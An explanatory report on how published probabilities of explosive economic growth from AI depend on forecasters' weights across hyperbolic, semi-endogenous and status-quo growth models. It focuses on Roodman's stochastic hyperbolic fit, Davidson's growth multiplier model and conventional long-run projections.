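# How published probabilities of explosive economic growth depend on the weights given to different growth models

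## What a published probability of explosive growth is made of

In the literature on artificial intelligence (AI) and the long-run economy, explosive growth means growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. GWP has lately grown by about 3% a year. Since 2020, researchers at or close to Open Philanthropy (a philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving) and the research institute Epoch AI have published probabilities that explosive growth will come this century. A forecaster's headline probability is a single figure that combines growth models with a guess at when AI will be able to do most human work. It depends heavily on how much the forecaster trusts each model.

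At 3% a year, output doubles in about 23 years and grows nineteenfold in a century. At 30%, it doubles in under three years and grows nineteenfold in about eleven. Davidson (2021) illustrates this pace in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* with the electrification of Britain and the United States, which lasted from 1880 to 1950 and would have taken seven years at ten times the speed.

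The definition varies slightly. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, the long Open Philanthropy report behind that post, sets the threshold at 30% annual GWP growth. In the appendix where he derives his own probabilities, he instead uses GWP per person and requires the growth to last more than ten years. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review from Epoch AI, require GWP to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes rebounds. If a war cut output from 100 to 70 and it recovered to 95 the next year, growth that year would be 36%, but output would still be below its earlier peak.

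### Three families of growth model

The world economy has never grown at 30% a year, so a forecaster has to rely on a model fitted to periods of slower growth. The published estimates draw on three families of models.

In hyperbolic growth the growth rate itself rises with the size of the economy. The equation is

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B), with B above 0,

where y is GWP and s is a constant. Dividing by y gives a growth rate of s·y^B. With B at zero this would be ordinary exponential growth at a fixed rate. With B above zero every doubling of output makes the next doubling quicker, and the solution,

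y = (y₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B),

reaches infinity at a finite date, when the bracket shrinks to nothing. If growth starts at rate g₀, that happens after 1/(B·g₀) years.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a version of this equation with random shocks to GWP since 10,000 BCE and put B at 0.55. A doubling of output then multiplies the growth rate by about 1.46. An economy that started at 3% and followed the curve without shocks would hit infinity in about 61 years, and its growth would pass 30% only six or seven years before the end. (Roodman's own median date is 2047, sooner than this because his fitted curve has growth near 7% already.)

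Infinite output is impossible, and forecasts from the equation have failed before. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted it to world population in 1960 and predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date they evidently chose as a joke. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, when Roodman published *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, his plain-language account of the work. He still thinks the curve is worth considering. He points out that if every input to production in a standard growth model can grow with output, the model essentially never produces steady growth unless the modeller assumes it.

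Semi-endogenous growth models put it in through population. In these models research drives technology, but ideas get harder to find. The core equation, in the notation of the economist Charles Jones, is

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^φ,

where A is the level of technology, L the number of researchers and δ a constant. The exponent λ falls below 1 if researchers get in each other's way. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones, and anything below 1 means that each further 1% of progress costs more research than the last. Divide by A and the growth rate of technology is δ·L^λ·A^(φ−1). For that rate to stay constant, the growth in L^λ has to offset the drag from A exactly. If researchers grow at rate n, technology therefore settles at a growth rate of

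g = λn/(1−φ).

Erdil and Besiroglu take their estimate of the ratio, 0.32, from a study of American research productivity by Bloom and colleagues. They write the ratio as λ/φ, but their φ is Jones's 1−φ, so with λ = 1 the estimate corresponds to a φ of about −2.1 in the equation above. Davidson uses −2, from the same study. If φ is −2.1, it takes about 8.6 times as many researchers to keep technology growing at the same rate after it has doubled. Technology then grows at about 1.3% a year (4/3.1) when n is 4%, and at about 0.3% when n is 1%.

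The world is heading roughly towards the second of those cases. The research workforce has grown faster than the population for decades because a rising share of workers went into research. Davidson cites an estimate that this rising share accounts for 58% of American growth since 1950, but the share cannot rise past 100%. Even in the United Nations' high projection, population growth slows from about 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100. Davidson also cites a semi-endogenous projection in which income per person grows by an average of 0.45% a year to 2100, before any allowance for slower population growth. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) still treats population growth as the fundamental driver of long-run growth.

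The third family is status-quo growth, in which income per person keeps growing at roughly its rate since 1900, about 1 to 3% a year. Davidson writes the statistical version as

g_t = μ + u_t,

where growth in year t is a constant mean μ plus a disturbance u that averages out to zero in the long run. For such a model to produce explosive growth, μ would have to be enormous and u would have to have cancelled it out, by luck, for the whole period on record. The probability is practically nil, and it is practically nil by construction. The equation describes the record of the rich countries since 1900 very well. It has no term for a change of regime.

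The theoretical case for a permanently constant growth rate is weaker than the idea's familiarity suggests. With a fixed number of researchers, the research equation produces constant growth for ever only if φ is exactly 1. Growth fades away if φ is 0.9 and accelerates to infinity if it is 1.1. Easy discoveries run out, which lowers φ, while old discoveries help with new ones, which raises it, and Davidson sees no reason why these two separate effects should cancel exactly. He counts this in favour of the semi-endogenous family, where constant growth needs only a steadily growing population, which the 20th century roughly had.

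### Why semi-endogenous models point both ways

Semi-endogenous models imply explosive growth once AI can replace workers, though they otherwise suggest that the economy will slow down. The explosive growth depends on accumulable inputs, which are inputs whose stock increases when output increases. Machines are accumulable because people invest part of what they produce in more machines.

For most of history, labour was accumulable too. More output meant more food and so more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Any number of factories can use the same design at once, so doubling the workers and machines is enough to double output, and doubling technology as well more than doubles it. Growth therefore speeds up when labour, capital and technology can all accumulate.

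From about 1880, families in the richer countries had fewer children as they grew wealthier, a change known as the demographic transition. Extra output now made people richer without increasing their number, which broke the feedback loop between output and population. On this account, that is why growth at the economic frontier stopped accelerating soon afterwards. Human labour today grows at whatever rate families choose, however much the economy produces.

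An AI system that could do any worker's job would be a machine that a firm can buy. More output would pay for more AI workers, some of them researchers, and labour would be accumulable again. In the research equation L would no longer be stuck at n. Erdil and Besiroglu write output in such an economy as Y = A·K^β, where K covers all capital, AI workers included, and show that growth is hyperbolic whenever

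λ/(1−φ) + β > 1

In Jones's notation, the first term is 0.32, so any β above 0.68 is enough for explosive growth. The usual argument puts β at 1, because duplicating every factory and its workers should double output. Output then follows dY/dt ∝ Y^c with c above 1, which is the same hyperbolic equation as before. Ideas are no easier to find, since φ is unchanged, but research effort now grows fast enough to more than compensate.

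It is less clear how much automation explosive growth requires. Davidson considers a version of the model in which capital and human labour share the tasks in both production and research. Without land, and with φ at −2, growth accelerates without limit only if capital's share of income exceeds 75%, compared with about 40% now. He puts limited weight on this threshold because it does not hold in more general versions of the model, but it shows why a good deal of automation might occur without causing an explosion.

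The historical part of the argument is also open to doubt. Most papers on very long-run growth emphasise a one-off structural change around the industrial revolution instead of a feedback loop that accelerated growth over millennia, and the data before 1500 are too poor to settle the matter. The best independent evidence for the loop is a 1993 comparison by the economist Michael Kremer of five regions that had been cut off from one another since about 10,000 BCE, including Tasmania, Australia and the Americas. Their levels of technology in 1500 ranked in exactly the order of their starting populations, which would happen by chance one time in 120. Davidson notes a rival explanation, that Eurasia had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia did. A forecaster who prefers the structural-change account has less reason to expect AI to restart acceleration, though growth models with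 no research equation can also yield explosive growth if AI workers are cheap enough.

### Turning models into one number

Each model, once fitted, gives its own probability of explosive growth by some date. That probability holds only if the model is right. Roodman is candid about this in a footnote: his simulated ranges include the randomness of history and the imprecision of his estimates, but not uncertainty about the correct structure of the model. To cover that last kind of uncertainty a forecaster assigns each model a weight w, the subjective probability that it is the right guide, and takes the average:

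P = Σ w·p.

A published probability of explosive growth is a weighted average of the probabilities under different growth models. Suppose a forecaster gives hyperbolic growth a weight of 0.2, semi-endogenous models 0.5, and status-quo growth 0.3, and puts the chance of explosive growth by 2100 under each at 90%, 30%, and 0%, respectively. The published probability is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0, or 33%.

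Moving an amount of weight d from model i to model j changes P by d·(p_j − p_i). Moving 0.1 from status-quo to hyperbolic growth raises the headline probability by 9 points, to 42%, while moving the same amount from status-quo growth to the semi-endogenous family raises it by 3. A headline's sensitivity is the number of points it moves when one weight or input changes. For a model weight, sensitivity depends on the gap between the two models' probabilities, so disagreement over how to divide weight between models that give nearly the same probability makes almost no difference to P.

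The other common form is a product,

P = a·c,

where a is the probability that AI able to replace human labour arrives in time (the AI-arrival probability) and c is the probability of explosive growth given such AI (the conditional explosion probability). Davidson publishes a floor in this form: more than 30% for the AI, times more than 1/3 for the explosion, gives at least 10%. With a at 50% and c at 60% the product is 30%, which is how the semi-endogenous family might have come by its figure in the example above. The two forms nest easily. Raising a by ten points then adds 6 points to the product, and raising c by ten adds 5.

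The product leaves out explosive growth from other causes, which would add a term (1 − a)·e, where e is the probability of explosive growth without the AI. Davidson puts e at 2%, so the omission makes little difference. The arrival date used for the AI matters more, because growth needs time to build up after the AI exists. A probability of explosive growth by 2100 therefore requires the probability that the AI arrives by some earlier year, and Davidson provisionally uses 2080. Multiplying his conditional figure by the probability of AI by 2100 would give too high a result.

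### Where judgement enters

A published probability of explosive growth depends partly on explicit weights given to different growth models. Davidson, for instance, thinks it about 75% likely that semi-endogenous models explain the steady growth of the recent past.

The weight on old data is harder to spot because it affects p within a model and never appears as a w. A model fitted only to the years since 1900 gives all earlier history a weight of zero. Roodman's fit allows for the uncertainty of ancient figures but does not discount them for their age. Davidson offers a setting between the two, in which an observation from 1820 gets 53% of the weight of one from 2000. Each choice involves a judgment about how relevant the Neolithic is to the 2080s, which no statistical test can settle.

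Forecasters also put weights on arguments. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a dozen, from regulation to people's preference for human-made goods, and estimate the probability that each is decisive. These estimates alone don't determine the overall probability of explosive growth, because the arguments overlap. If two objections each have a 20% chance of blocking explosive growth, the chance that neither does is 64% if they are independent, but 80% if they would succeed or fail together.

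The arrival probability a comes from AI forecasts and is often itself a weighted average of a few sources. Davidson uses three, with weights of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15. An error in a changes the headline probability by c times that error.

Individual people chose all of these weights. Roodman states that he alone is responsible for the views in his paper, and Davidson says that on a different day his probability of explosive growth might be as low as 15% or as high as 60%. Open Philanthropy published both works, but the numbers do not necessarily represent the organisation's view.

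### Conditional and unconditional headlines

A probability of explosive growth that assumes advanced AI is not directly comparable with one that does not. Davidson gives a probability of about 60% if AI systems that can replace human workers arrive in time, and about 30% overall. If another forecaster gave 40% overall, a reader who compared that with Davidson's 60% might conclude that Davidson thinks explosive growth is more likely, even though his overall probability is lower.

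Erdil and Besiroglu mistakenly describe Davidson's 30% as conditional on sufficiently advanced AI. In his appendix, he gives it as the overall probability. If it were conditional, and the AI had an even chance of arriving in time, his overall probability would be only 15%. Erdil and Besiroglu's own estimate, odds of "about even" by the end of the century, is for widespread automation and explosive growth both happening, so it is comparable to Davidson's 30%.

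Converting between conditional and unconditional probabilities of explosive growth requires the forecaster's own probability that the AI in question will arrive, which not everyone publishes. It also requires checking which AI the condition describes. In Davidson's thought experiment, AI robots do every human job more cheaply than people do. His arrival forecast instead uses a "virtual worker", an AI that can do whatever a top-quality human could do remotely. He assumes that the virtual worker would soon lead to the necessary robots. A forecaster who doubts that assumption should give explosive growth a lower probability conditional on the virtual worker than on the robots, even if they agree with him about every growth model.

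## Roodman's hyperbolic fit and Davidson's adjustment of it

Roodman's model, released in June 2020 and posted to arXiv in May 2026, is the most careful source of a probability of explosive growth for forecasters who put weight on hyperbolic growth. It makes explosive growth this century close to certain. Davidson changed how the model handles runs of slow growth and how much it relies on old data, and his version gives a 50% chance of explosive growth by 2093. Both used the same estimates of gross world product since 10,000 BCE.

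### History as one random path

Earlier authors mostly fitted a smooth hyperbolic curve to the past and left every departure from it as unexplained error. Roodman treats the record as one path of a random process. In another run of the same process an epidemic might have delayed the wheel by a thousand years, and output would have grown from that lower level ever after. His equation is

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW,

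where Y is GWP in billions of 1990 dollars. The term in s is ordinary hyperbolic growth. The term in δ, which turns out slightly negative, is depreciation: knowledge and equipment wear away at a constant rate. The last term adds the shocks, with dW a tiny random step and σ setting its size.

Roodman's preferred estimates are 0.55 for the scale effect B, with a standard error of 0.05, and 0.000147 for s. They use 36 data points, spaced ten years apart after 1950. A statistical test decisively rejects ordinary exponential growth.

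Roodman chose the form of the random term so that substituting X = Y^(−B), where Y is output, makes the equation solvable. X shrinks as output grows, reaches zero when output becomes infinite, and follows a process already familiar in finance. With the fitted parameters, X fell from about 0.77 in 10,000 BCE to 0.0021 in 2019. Its average drift is now about −0.000072 a year, which would bring it to zero roughly 28 years after 2019, in 2047, Roodman's median year of infinite output. Random shocks also move X, but they get smaller as X shrinks.

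Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable. Instead, starting from GWP in 2019, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 10^−69. Paths in this model end either at infinity or in decay towards nothing, and depreciation outruns reinvestment only when GWP is below about $0.07 billion, enough to keep some 170,000 people at subsistence. So 10^−69 is roughly the probability that random shocks shrink the world economy a millionfold. It doesn't measure the chance that growth settles down at 2% a year, because the model excludes that outcome. Other choices of data give figures from about 10^−43 to 10^−153, but the model still excludes steady growth.

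### Infinite output and the first year of 30% growth

Roodman's median year for output to become infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. That range covers only uncertainty about the median, and individual simulated histories spread more widely. Since output cannot become infinite, a published probability of explosive growth depends instead on when growth first exceeds 30%.

Davidson reran the model to find that year. His median is 2043, with a 10th percentile of 2034 and a 90th of 2065. (Elsewhere in the same report, the three dates are 2044, 2033 and 2063.) This version of the hyperbolic model gives a 70% chance by 2050 and well over 90% by 2100, before allowing for doubt about whether the model is right.

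### How the dates move with the data

Roodman reran the fit on several other series. The dates below are for infinite output, from the position in 2019.

| Data | Scale effect B | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| GWP since 10,000 BCE, ten-yearly after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, annual after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| GWP since 1 million BCE, ten-yearly after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| The same, annual after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
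| World population since 10,000 BCE | 0.56 | 2175 |
| GWP per person since 10,000 BCE | 1.70 | 2028 |
| French GDP per person since 10,000 BCE | 0.95 | 2065 |

The choice between annual and ten-yearly data after 1950 moves the preferred date by 26 years. He thins the data because annual output fluctuates around a trend, so a boom year tends to precede a weaker one. With annual data, this pattern would bias the fit towards finding that a bigger economy grows more slowly. That reasoning is sensible, but he prefers the resulting estimate only "mildly", and a reader should probably treat 2047 and 2073 as alternative estimates of the same date.

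When the series is extended back to a million years ago, the annual version implies that a human economy starting at that date has a 97.8% chance of never taking off. Roodman simulated 99 such histories, and one exploded within a quarter of a million years while the rest decayed. Humanity may have been very lucky, with only lucky populations surviving to fit models. Roodman thinks it at least as relevant that the model is incomplete and that a single set of parameters may not fit the periods before and after the evolution of language, which is why he starts in 10,000 BCE.

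The population result deserves more attention than the two per-person results, because the per-person fits are poor. When started from 10,000 BCE, their median paths reach infinity before 6600 BCE. Population has nearly the same scale effect as GWP, because until about 1800 growth in output was mostly growth in population. But its median date for reaching infinity is 2175, because birth rates have fallen so far.

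The forecast also depends on the first year of data used. Davidson found that dropping the data before 1 CE moves the median first year of 30% growth only from 2043 to 2051. Starting the data in 1000 CE moves it to 2091, in 1600 to 2171, and in 1800 to 2213. Models of this type fitted only to the years since 1950 typically imply that growth will slow and output will level off. The early date therefore depends on treating slow growth in the first millennium as evidence about the 21st century.

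### How good are the ancient figures?

For most of the period, the GWP series is a population estimate multiplied by a guess at income per person. Roodman takes population before 1500 from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. He sets income in 10,000 BCE at $400 a year, the economist Angus Maddison's figure for subsistence, and uses Maddison's estimates for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. For the years between, he assumes income rose and fell with population. This sometimes gives the wrong result. For example, his series has income per person falling from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, although historians think average income in Europe rose after the Black Death, when fewer workers shared the same land.

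Published population series rarely differ by more than 30%, but researchers have copied and adjusted one another's figures for decades, so the agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. Roodman quotes McEvedy and Jones acknowledging that they occasionally guessed.

To allow for errors in the historical figures, Roodman borrows error margins from a database built for climate modelling. They fall from 100% for 10,000 BCE to 75% for 1 CE, 25% for 1700 and 1% for today. He gives the oldest observations a third of the weight of modern ones. He also reruns the fit with all the old figures lowered or raised in line with these margins, which changes gross world product (GWP) in 10,000 BCE to 37% or 272% of the original estimate. The median year of infinite output moves only to 2050 with the lower figures and 2043 with the higher ones. Roodman also tests a rival GWP series by the economist Brad De Long.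 When both series are cut off in 2000, the median is 2022 with De Long's figures and 2031 with Roodman's.

So errors in the general level of ancient output hardly matter. But the scaling test shifts every old figure in the same direction, by an amount that fades smoothly towards the present. It therefore cannot show what would happen if the shape of the series were wrong, for instance if growth had been flat for several thousand years and then jumped.

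### Where the fit fails

Roodman counts it as a virtue of his model that its errors can be measured. For each date, he refitted the model to the earlier data alone, simulated 10,000 paths forward, and checked where actual GWP fell among them. If the model were right, the resulting percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100, with no pattern from one date to the next. Roodman reports that GWP in 1820 fell at the 95th percentile, and the observations for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. Growth during the industrial revolution was thus much faster than the model predicted from earlier data. Growth since 1990 has been slower than predicted, with all four observations below the 30th percentile.

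Roodman's preferred fit passes a test of whether the percentiles spread evenly, though he suspects that this is only because the sample is small. It fails the test of independence (p = 0.007) because periods of fast growth cluster, as do periods of slow growth. The model's errors also cluster for French income per person, which Davidson found grew more slowly than predicted at every date after 1870. This is what one would expect if the demographic transition, which began at about that time, broke the feedback loop.

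The clustering directly affects the forecast. At the 2019 level of GWP, the fitted growth rate s·Y^B is 0.000147 × 73,640^0.55, or about 7.1%. Actual growth that year was 2.9%. The model treats the shortfall as a series of random shocks with no bearing on the future, so its median path starts at 7.1%. Davidson thinks this is where the model goes wrong. Whatever has held growth down for fifty years, whether lower fertility or a shift of spending towards services, could easily hold it down for another twenty.

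There is a further conflict, with the evidence on research. If every input can accumulate, B can be converted into the research exponent φ. Roodman's conversion, with research measured in money spent, is

φ ≈ 2B − 1/(2B),

which gives about 0.2 for B = 0.55. A given amount of spending would then add about as much to technology as it ever did. But when he applied the same definition to American data for 1930 to 2015, φ came out at −3. Putting −3 into the formula gives a B of about 0.15. Each doubling of output would then raise the growth rate by 11% instead of 46%, and a smooth climb from 3% growth to 30% would take about two centuries instead of about 54 years. His answer is that ideas may have become harder to find in the last half-century without any clear trend over the longer run. That is possible, but it leaves open which value applies to the next half-century.

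### What Roodman takes from it

Roodman calls the exercise an outside view, meaning a forecast from the historical record that ignores the particulars of the present case. He wants it to challenge the usual expectation of steady growth without replacing it, and he does not predict infinite output or even explosive growth in the 2040s. The infinities are a sign that something the model leaves out must eventually matter, and Roodman discusses three candidates.

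Roodman's equation assumes that each innovation spreads round the world instantly. In reality adoption takes years, and any delay, however short, prevents output from becoming infinite. Output could still become enormous, and he thinks AI is the most plausible way for that to happen. He also notes that his equations hold investment rates fixed, although people would surely change their behaviour in an economy growing that fast.

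The remaining candidate is natural resources. Roodman added a stock of them to a simulated economy with four other inputs. The stock regrew by 0.1% a year while production ran it down. The take-off came about a thousand years earlier than it had without resources, because they had been building up. Production then exhausted them, and output fell to zero. A model of accelerating growth can therefore fit the long historical rise in output without going to infinity, so the absurdity of infinite output is not a reason to reject the whole class of models.

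In another pair of simulations, Roodman changed the starting level of technology and capital from 0.03117 to 0.03107. With the higher figure, the economy stagnated for centuries and then exploded around 1800, while with the lower one it decayed. Roodman concludes that economies whose growth rises with their size are unstable, and that the long-run record points to a future that diverges from the present, upwards or downwards. This supports giving explosive growth more than a negligible probability, but it doesn't specify that probability, and a downward divergence would count as no explosive growth.

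### The growth multiplier model

Davidson built what he calls the growth multiplier model to estimate the probability of explosive growth. In both his model and Roodman's, growth changes as output rises, but in Davidson's a period of slow growth carries over into later periods. The user can also give recent history more weight.

The model divides history into periods in which GWP grows by a fixed factor r (he prefers 1.6). It divides the average growth rate in each period by the rate in the period before to get a growth multiplier. To project forward, it draws one of these multipliers at random, multiplies the latest growth rate by it, and calculates how long GWP will take to grow by another factor of r at the new rate. It repeats these steps, with a new draw, for each later period.

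Applying the method to Roodman's GWP series gives the following figures for the most recent periods.

| Period | Growth per year | Multiplier from the period before |
|---|---|---|
| 1934–1956 | 2.2% | |
| 1956–1966 | 4.7% | 2.16 |
| 1966–1977 | 4.4% | 0.93 |
| 1977–1993 | 2.9% | 0.66 |
| 1993–2005 | 3.9% | 1.33 |
| 2005–2019 | 3.5% | 0.90 |

Suppose the first draw is 1.33. Growth in the next period is then 3.5% × 1.33, or 4.7%. The period lasts ln(1.6)/ln(1.047) ≈ 10 years and ends in 2029 with GWP at $118 trillion. If the next draw is 0.66, growth drops to 3.1% and the following period lasts 15 years, until about 2045. If it is 2.16, growth rises to 10% and the period ends by 2034.

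Slow growth persists because each new rate starts from the previous one and does not return to a trend line. This alone delays explosive growth. Roodman's B implies an average multiplier of about 1.3 when r is 1.6. Even if every draw equaled that average, growth would not pass 30% until about 2060, because it starts from 3.5% rather than 7.1%. Actual draws vary. A few low ones early on can delay explosive growth by decades, while three draws of 2.16 in a row would bring 30% growth before 2030. The 2.16 figure comes from comparing the post-war boom with a period that included the Depression and a world war, so it is debatable whether it belongs in the list.

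Davidson's discount makes older multipliers less likely to be drawn. At his preferred setting of 0.9, an observation's weight falls by a tenth for each halving of GWP going back in time. An observation from 1940 has 73% of the weight of one from 2000, and one from 3000 BCE has 23%. When r is 1.6, the list has about 21 multipliers, and the discount raises the latest one's chance of being drawn only from 5% to roughly 9%.

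With these settings, the model gives a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2036, 50% by 2093 and 70% by 2200. It also gives a 15% chance that explosive growth never happens.

The 15% chance of "never" comes from an unusual rule. Each time the model draws a multiplier, it returns it to the list with a copy, so a future with several slow periods becomes more likely to have further slow ones. Without the rule, the list would stay fixed, and because its multipliers average more than 1, growth would drift upwards and eventually pass 30%, making the chance of "never" zero. Davidson reports this result when he removes the rule, though the median moves by only three years, to 2090. He defends the rule by arguing that a model should respond to simulated evidence as it would to real evidence. Roodman's model doesn't, and after a million simulated years of constant GWP it would still predict that rapid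 growth would resume at once. The principle seems sound, but it means that the 15% depends more on a rule for learning from simulated futures than on the GWP data.

### What moves the median

Davidson tabulated the median first year of explosive growth for different values of r and the discount. A discount of 1 gives all periods equal weight.

| Factor r | Discount 1 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
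|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2071 | 2072 | 2075 | 2081 | 2090 | 2100 | 2105 |
| 1.6 | 2084 | 2088 | 2093 | 2105 | 2130 | 2173 | 2274 |
| 1.3 | 2087 | 2096 | 2108 | 2130 | 2170 | 2282 | 3756 |
| 1.1 | 2073 | 2084 | 2098 | 2116 | 2141 | 2182 | 2228 |

The column for a discount of 1 isolates the effect of letting slow growth persist, which statisticians call serial correlation. This persistence delays the median by 28 to 44 years compared with 2043 in Roodman's model; Davidson rounds the delay to 30 to 50 years. At r = 1.6, his preferred discount adds only about ten more years. Most of the difference between the two models' medians therefore comes from a judgement about whether the slow growth of recent decades is temporary bad luck.

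On that judgement Davidson thinks he has gone too far. He describes the two models as opposite ends of a scale. Write the random part of growth in period t as

R_t = ε·R_(t−1) + a new shock.

Roodman's model sets ε at 0, so luck never carries over, while the growth multiplier model behaves as if ε were 1, so luck carries over permanently. Davidson expects the truth to lie between the two, with some return to the long-run trend, but he did not build a model of that case. Its median date for explosive growth would presumably fall between the 2040s and the 2090s.

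A discount of 0.9 seems to have little effect on the forecast, but lower values have much more. At 0.8, with r = 1.6, the median date is 2130, so the probability of explosive growth by 2100 is below 50%. Davidson rejects discounts of 0.8 and below because they give so much weight to the last fifty years. Yet at 0.8 an observation from 1940 still has half the weight of one from 2000, and one from 1820 has a quarter. Someone who thinks the demographic transition changed how growth works could consider a quarter a lot of weight for 1820.

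He also distrusts values of r below 1.5. The ancient figures are too far apart to show what happened while GWP grew by a factor of 1.3, and short modern periods pick up business cycles. A recession and the recovery from it cancel out in reality, but the model draws them independently, so it exaggerates how much growth can change. Excluding these values removes the bottom two rows, which include the most extreme dates, but the dates for r = 2 and r = 1.6 still differ by 18 years at his preferred discount.

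The growth multiplier model measures changes in growth as ratios, a choice that is not in the table but may matter more than either input. If growth went from 2% to 3%, the model records a multiplier of 1.5, though it could have recorded an increase of one percentage point. Davidson says that using differences would make the predicted date of explosive growth much later. He chose ratios because in Roodman's equation a given proportional rise in output multiplies the growth rate by a fixed amount. The model therefore assumes the form of the relationship between output and growth and uses the data to estimate its direction and speed, so it is not an independent test of hyperbolic growth.

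The early part of the forecast is less sensitive to the start date of the data. Starting anywhere from 10,000 BCE to 1300 CE puts the 10% date between 2035 and 2038 and the median between 2082 and 2093. Starting in 1800 moves the 10% date only to 2059, but the median to 2302. Davidson doesn't take the exact dates seriously. He thinks his results are closer than Roodman's to a reasonable outside view, provided the basic account of accelerating growth is correct. Neither model corrects for the fact that extra output no longer produces extra people. Davidson accounts for this only later, in his overall estimate, when he considers whether AI will arrive.

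### A smooth climb or a few steps

Both models assume that the growth rate has tended to rise all along. The alternative is that it rose in a small number of steps, with long stretches of roughly constant growth between them.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a version of this in 2000. As Roodman describes it, Hanson modelled two million years of world output as a sum of exponential terms, each growing at its own constant rate. A fast-growing term that starts out tiny has little effect for a long time, then overtakes the others and determines the overall growth rate. The toolmaking, agricultural and industrial eras are three such growth modes. Hanson used the differences between past modes to project the next one, in which output would double in a matter of days, far faster than the threshold for explosive growth. If new modes kept arriving, their sum would closely resemble a hyperbola,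 so Hanson's model would give nearly the same growth path as Roodman's.

Ben Garfinkel, who commented on drafts of both reports, interprets the history differently. In Davidson's summary of his view, growth rose in one slow step between about 1500 and 1900 and was not accelerating before or after. Garfinkel also doubts that new ideas were the main source of growth before the industrial revolution. If he is right, the feedback loop was absent from most of the historical record.

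Roodman's series gives this reading some support. It implies growth of about 0.13% a year in the last millennium BCE, 0.04% in the first millennium CE, 0.17% from 1000 to 1500 and 0.19% from 1500 to 1700. The rate then rose to 0.5% in 1700 to 1820 and 2.1% in 1870 to 1913. Some 2,500 years of nearly flat growth followed by a tenfold rise does not readily suggest a smooth curve, although a hyperbolic process with large shocks could produce this pattern, and the early figures are too uncertain to rely on heavily.

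Davidson accepts that important structural changes happened around the industrial revolution, but still thinks the feedback loop probably played a large part over the long run. Some of the best-known models contain both. He adds that Garfinkel's view should probably include an earlier step around 10,000 BCE, with the spread of farming. His main reply is that steps do not rule out explosive growth. Anyone who argues that they do has to explain why growth has stepped up before but will not again.

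The reply is fair, but it barely narrows the range of plausible probabilities. Two steps in 12,000 years imply about a 1% chance of another by 2100 if the chance is constant per year. If it is instead constant per doubling of GWP, the chance is about one in three, because GWP doubled some 15 times over those years and will double about three more times by 2100 at 3% growth. The new step would also have to be quick to produce 30% growth by 2100. On Garfinkel's reading, the last one took four centuries, and if another began tomorrow at that pace, growth would still be far below 30% in 2100.

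## Projections that extend growth since 1900

Economists who project the world economy to 2100, often for climate research, usually base their projections only on growth since about 1900. Some use statistical models of slow movements in growth, some use growth models in which technology improves at a preset rate, and some ask experts. All three methods project status-quo growth. Both kinds of model give explosive growth almost no probability because their equations include no mechanism that could produce it. The experts' answers allow a higher probability of explosive growth than the usual summary suggests.

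The world economy is still close to the status-quo path. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts world growth at 3.5% in 2025 and forecasts 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Population growth accounts for nearly one percentage point of this growth, so income per person is rising by a little over 2% a year. The IMF's forecast assumes that the boom in demand for AI will moderate. Roodman's fitted curve put growth near 7% in 2019, so the years since then favour the status-quo projections, though they are weak evidence about the 2080s.

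### Averaging over decades

Low-frequency models filter out booms and recessions and use only the slow movements in past growth to forecast its average over coming decades. In the simplest version, with its constant mean μ and yearly disturbances u, the average over the next T years is

average growth = μ + (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_T)/T.

Good and bad years largely cancel in a long-run average. If the annual disturbances are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, average growth over T years has a standard deviation of σ/√T. If μ is 2% and σ is 2 percentage points, the standard deviation of a 75-year average is 0.23 points, and an average of 30% would be about 120 standard deviations away. This understates the uncertainty, because real disturbances persist and nobody knows μ exactly. But even if the standard deviation of the average were five times as large, 30% would still be about 24 standard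 deviations away.

A more flexible version lets the mean growth rate drift by a random amount each year, so in principle it could reach 30%. For a 5% chance that the mean is at least that high in 2100, the yearly drift would need a standard deviation of about 2 points. Drift of that size would typically have moved the mean by about 22 points since 1900, but growth in the richest countries has stayed near 2%. This is evidence against explosive growth arriving by gradual drift, but it isn't evidence about growth from a new cause, such as AI workers.

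### Technology at a preset rate

In the growth models behind most of these projections, output depends on technology A, capital K and labour L:

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α).

Only capital responds to output, through investment. The modeller takes labour from population projections and usually assumes that technology improves at a constant rate a. If labour grows at n, output grows at

g_Y = a + α·g_K + (1−α)·n,

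where g_K is the growth of capital. In the long run capital and output grow together, and income per person grows at a/(1−α). With α at 0.4 and a at 1.2%, that is 2% a year. The model does not explain this figure, since the modeller put it in by choosing a.

Extra investment can't produce explosive growth either. With those values and n at 0.5%, output could grow by 30% in a year only if capital grew by 71%. If capital is worth three years' output and 5% of it wears out each year, a society that invested everything it produced would expand its capital by 28% in a year and its output by about 13%. Growth would then slow, because each new machine adds less output when the number of workers hardly changes. For steady growth of 30%, the modeller would have to set a at about 18% instead of 1.2%.

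The probability of explosive growth in such a model is therefore the probability the modeller gives to an enormous a. Many modellers do not state one. In *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Productivity Growth*, an early version of their work, Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus complained that forecasters tended to offer ranges of point estimates instead of full probability distributions. The United States government similarly used five scenarios to 2100 to estimate the cost of carbon emissions, and critics faulted these for not spanning the true uncertainty, as *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* recounts. A set of scenarios ranging from 1% to 3% growth, for example, gives no estimate of the probability of 30% growth.

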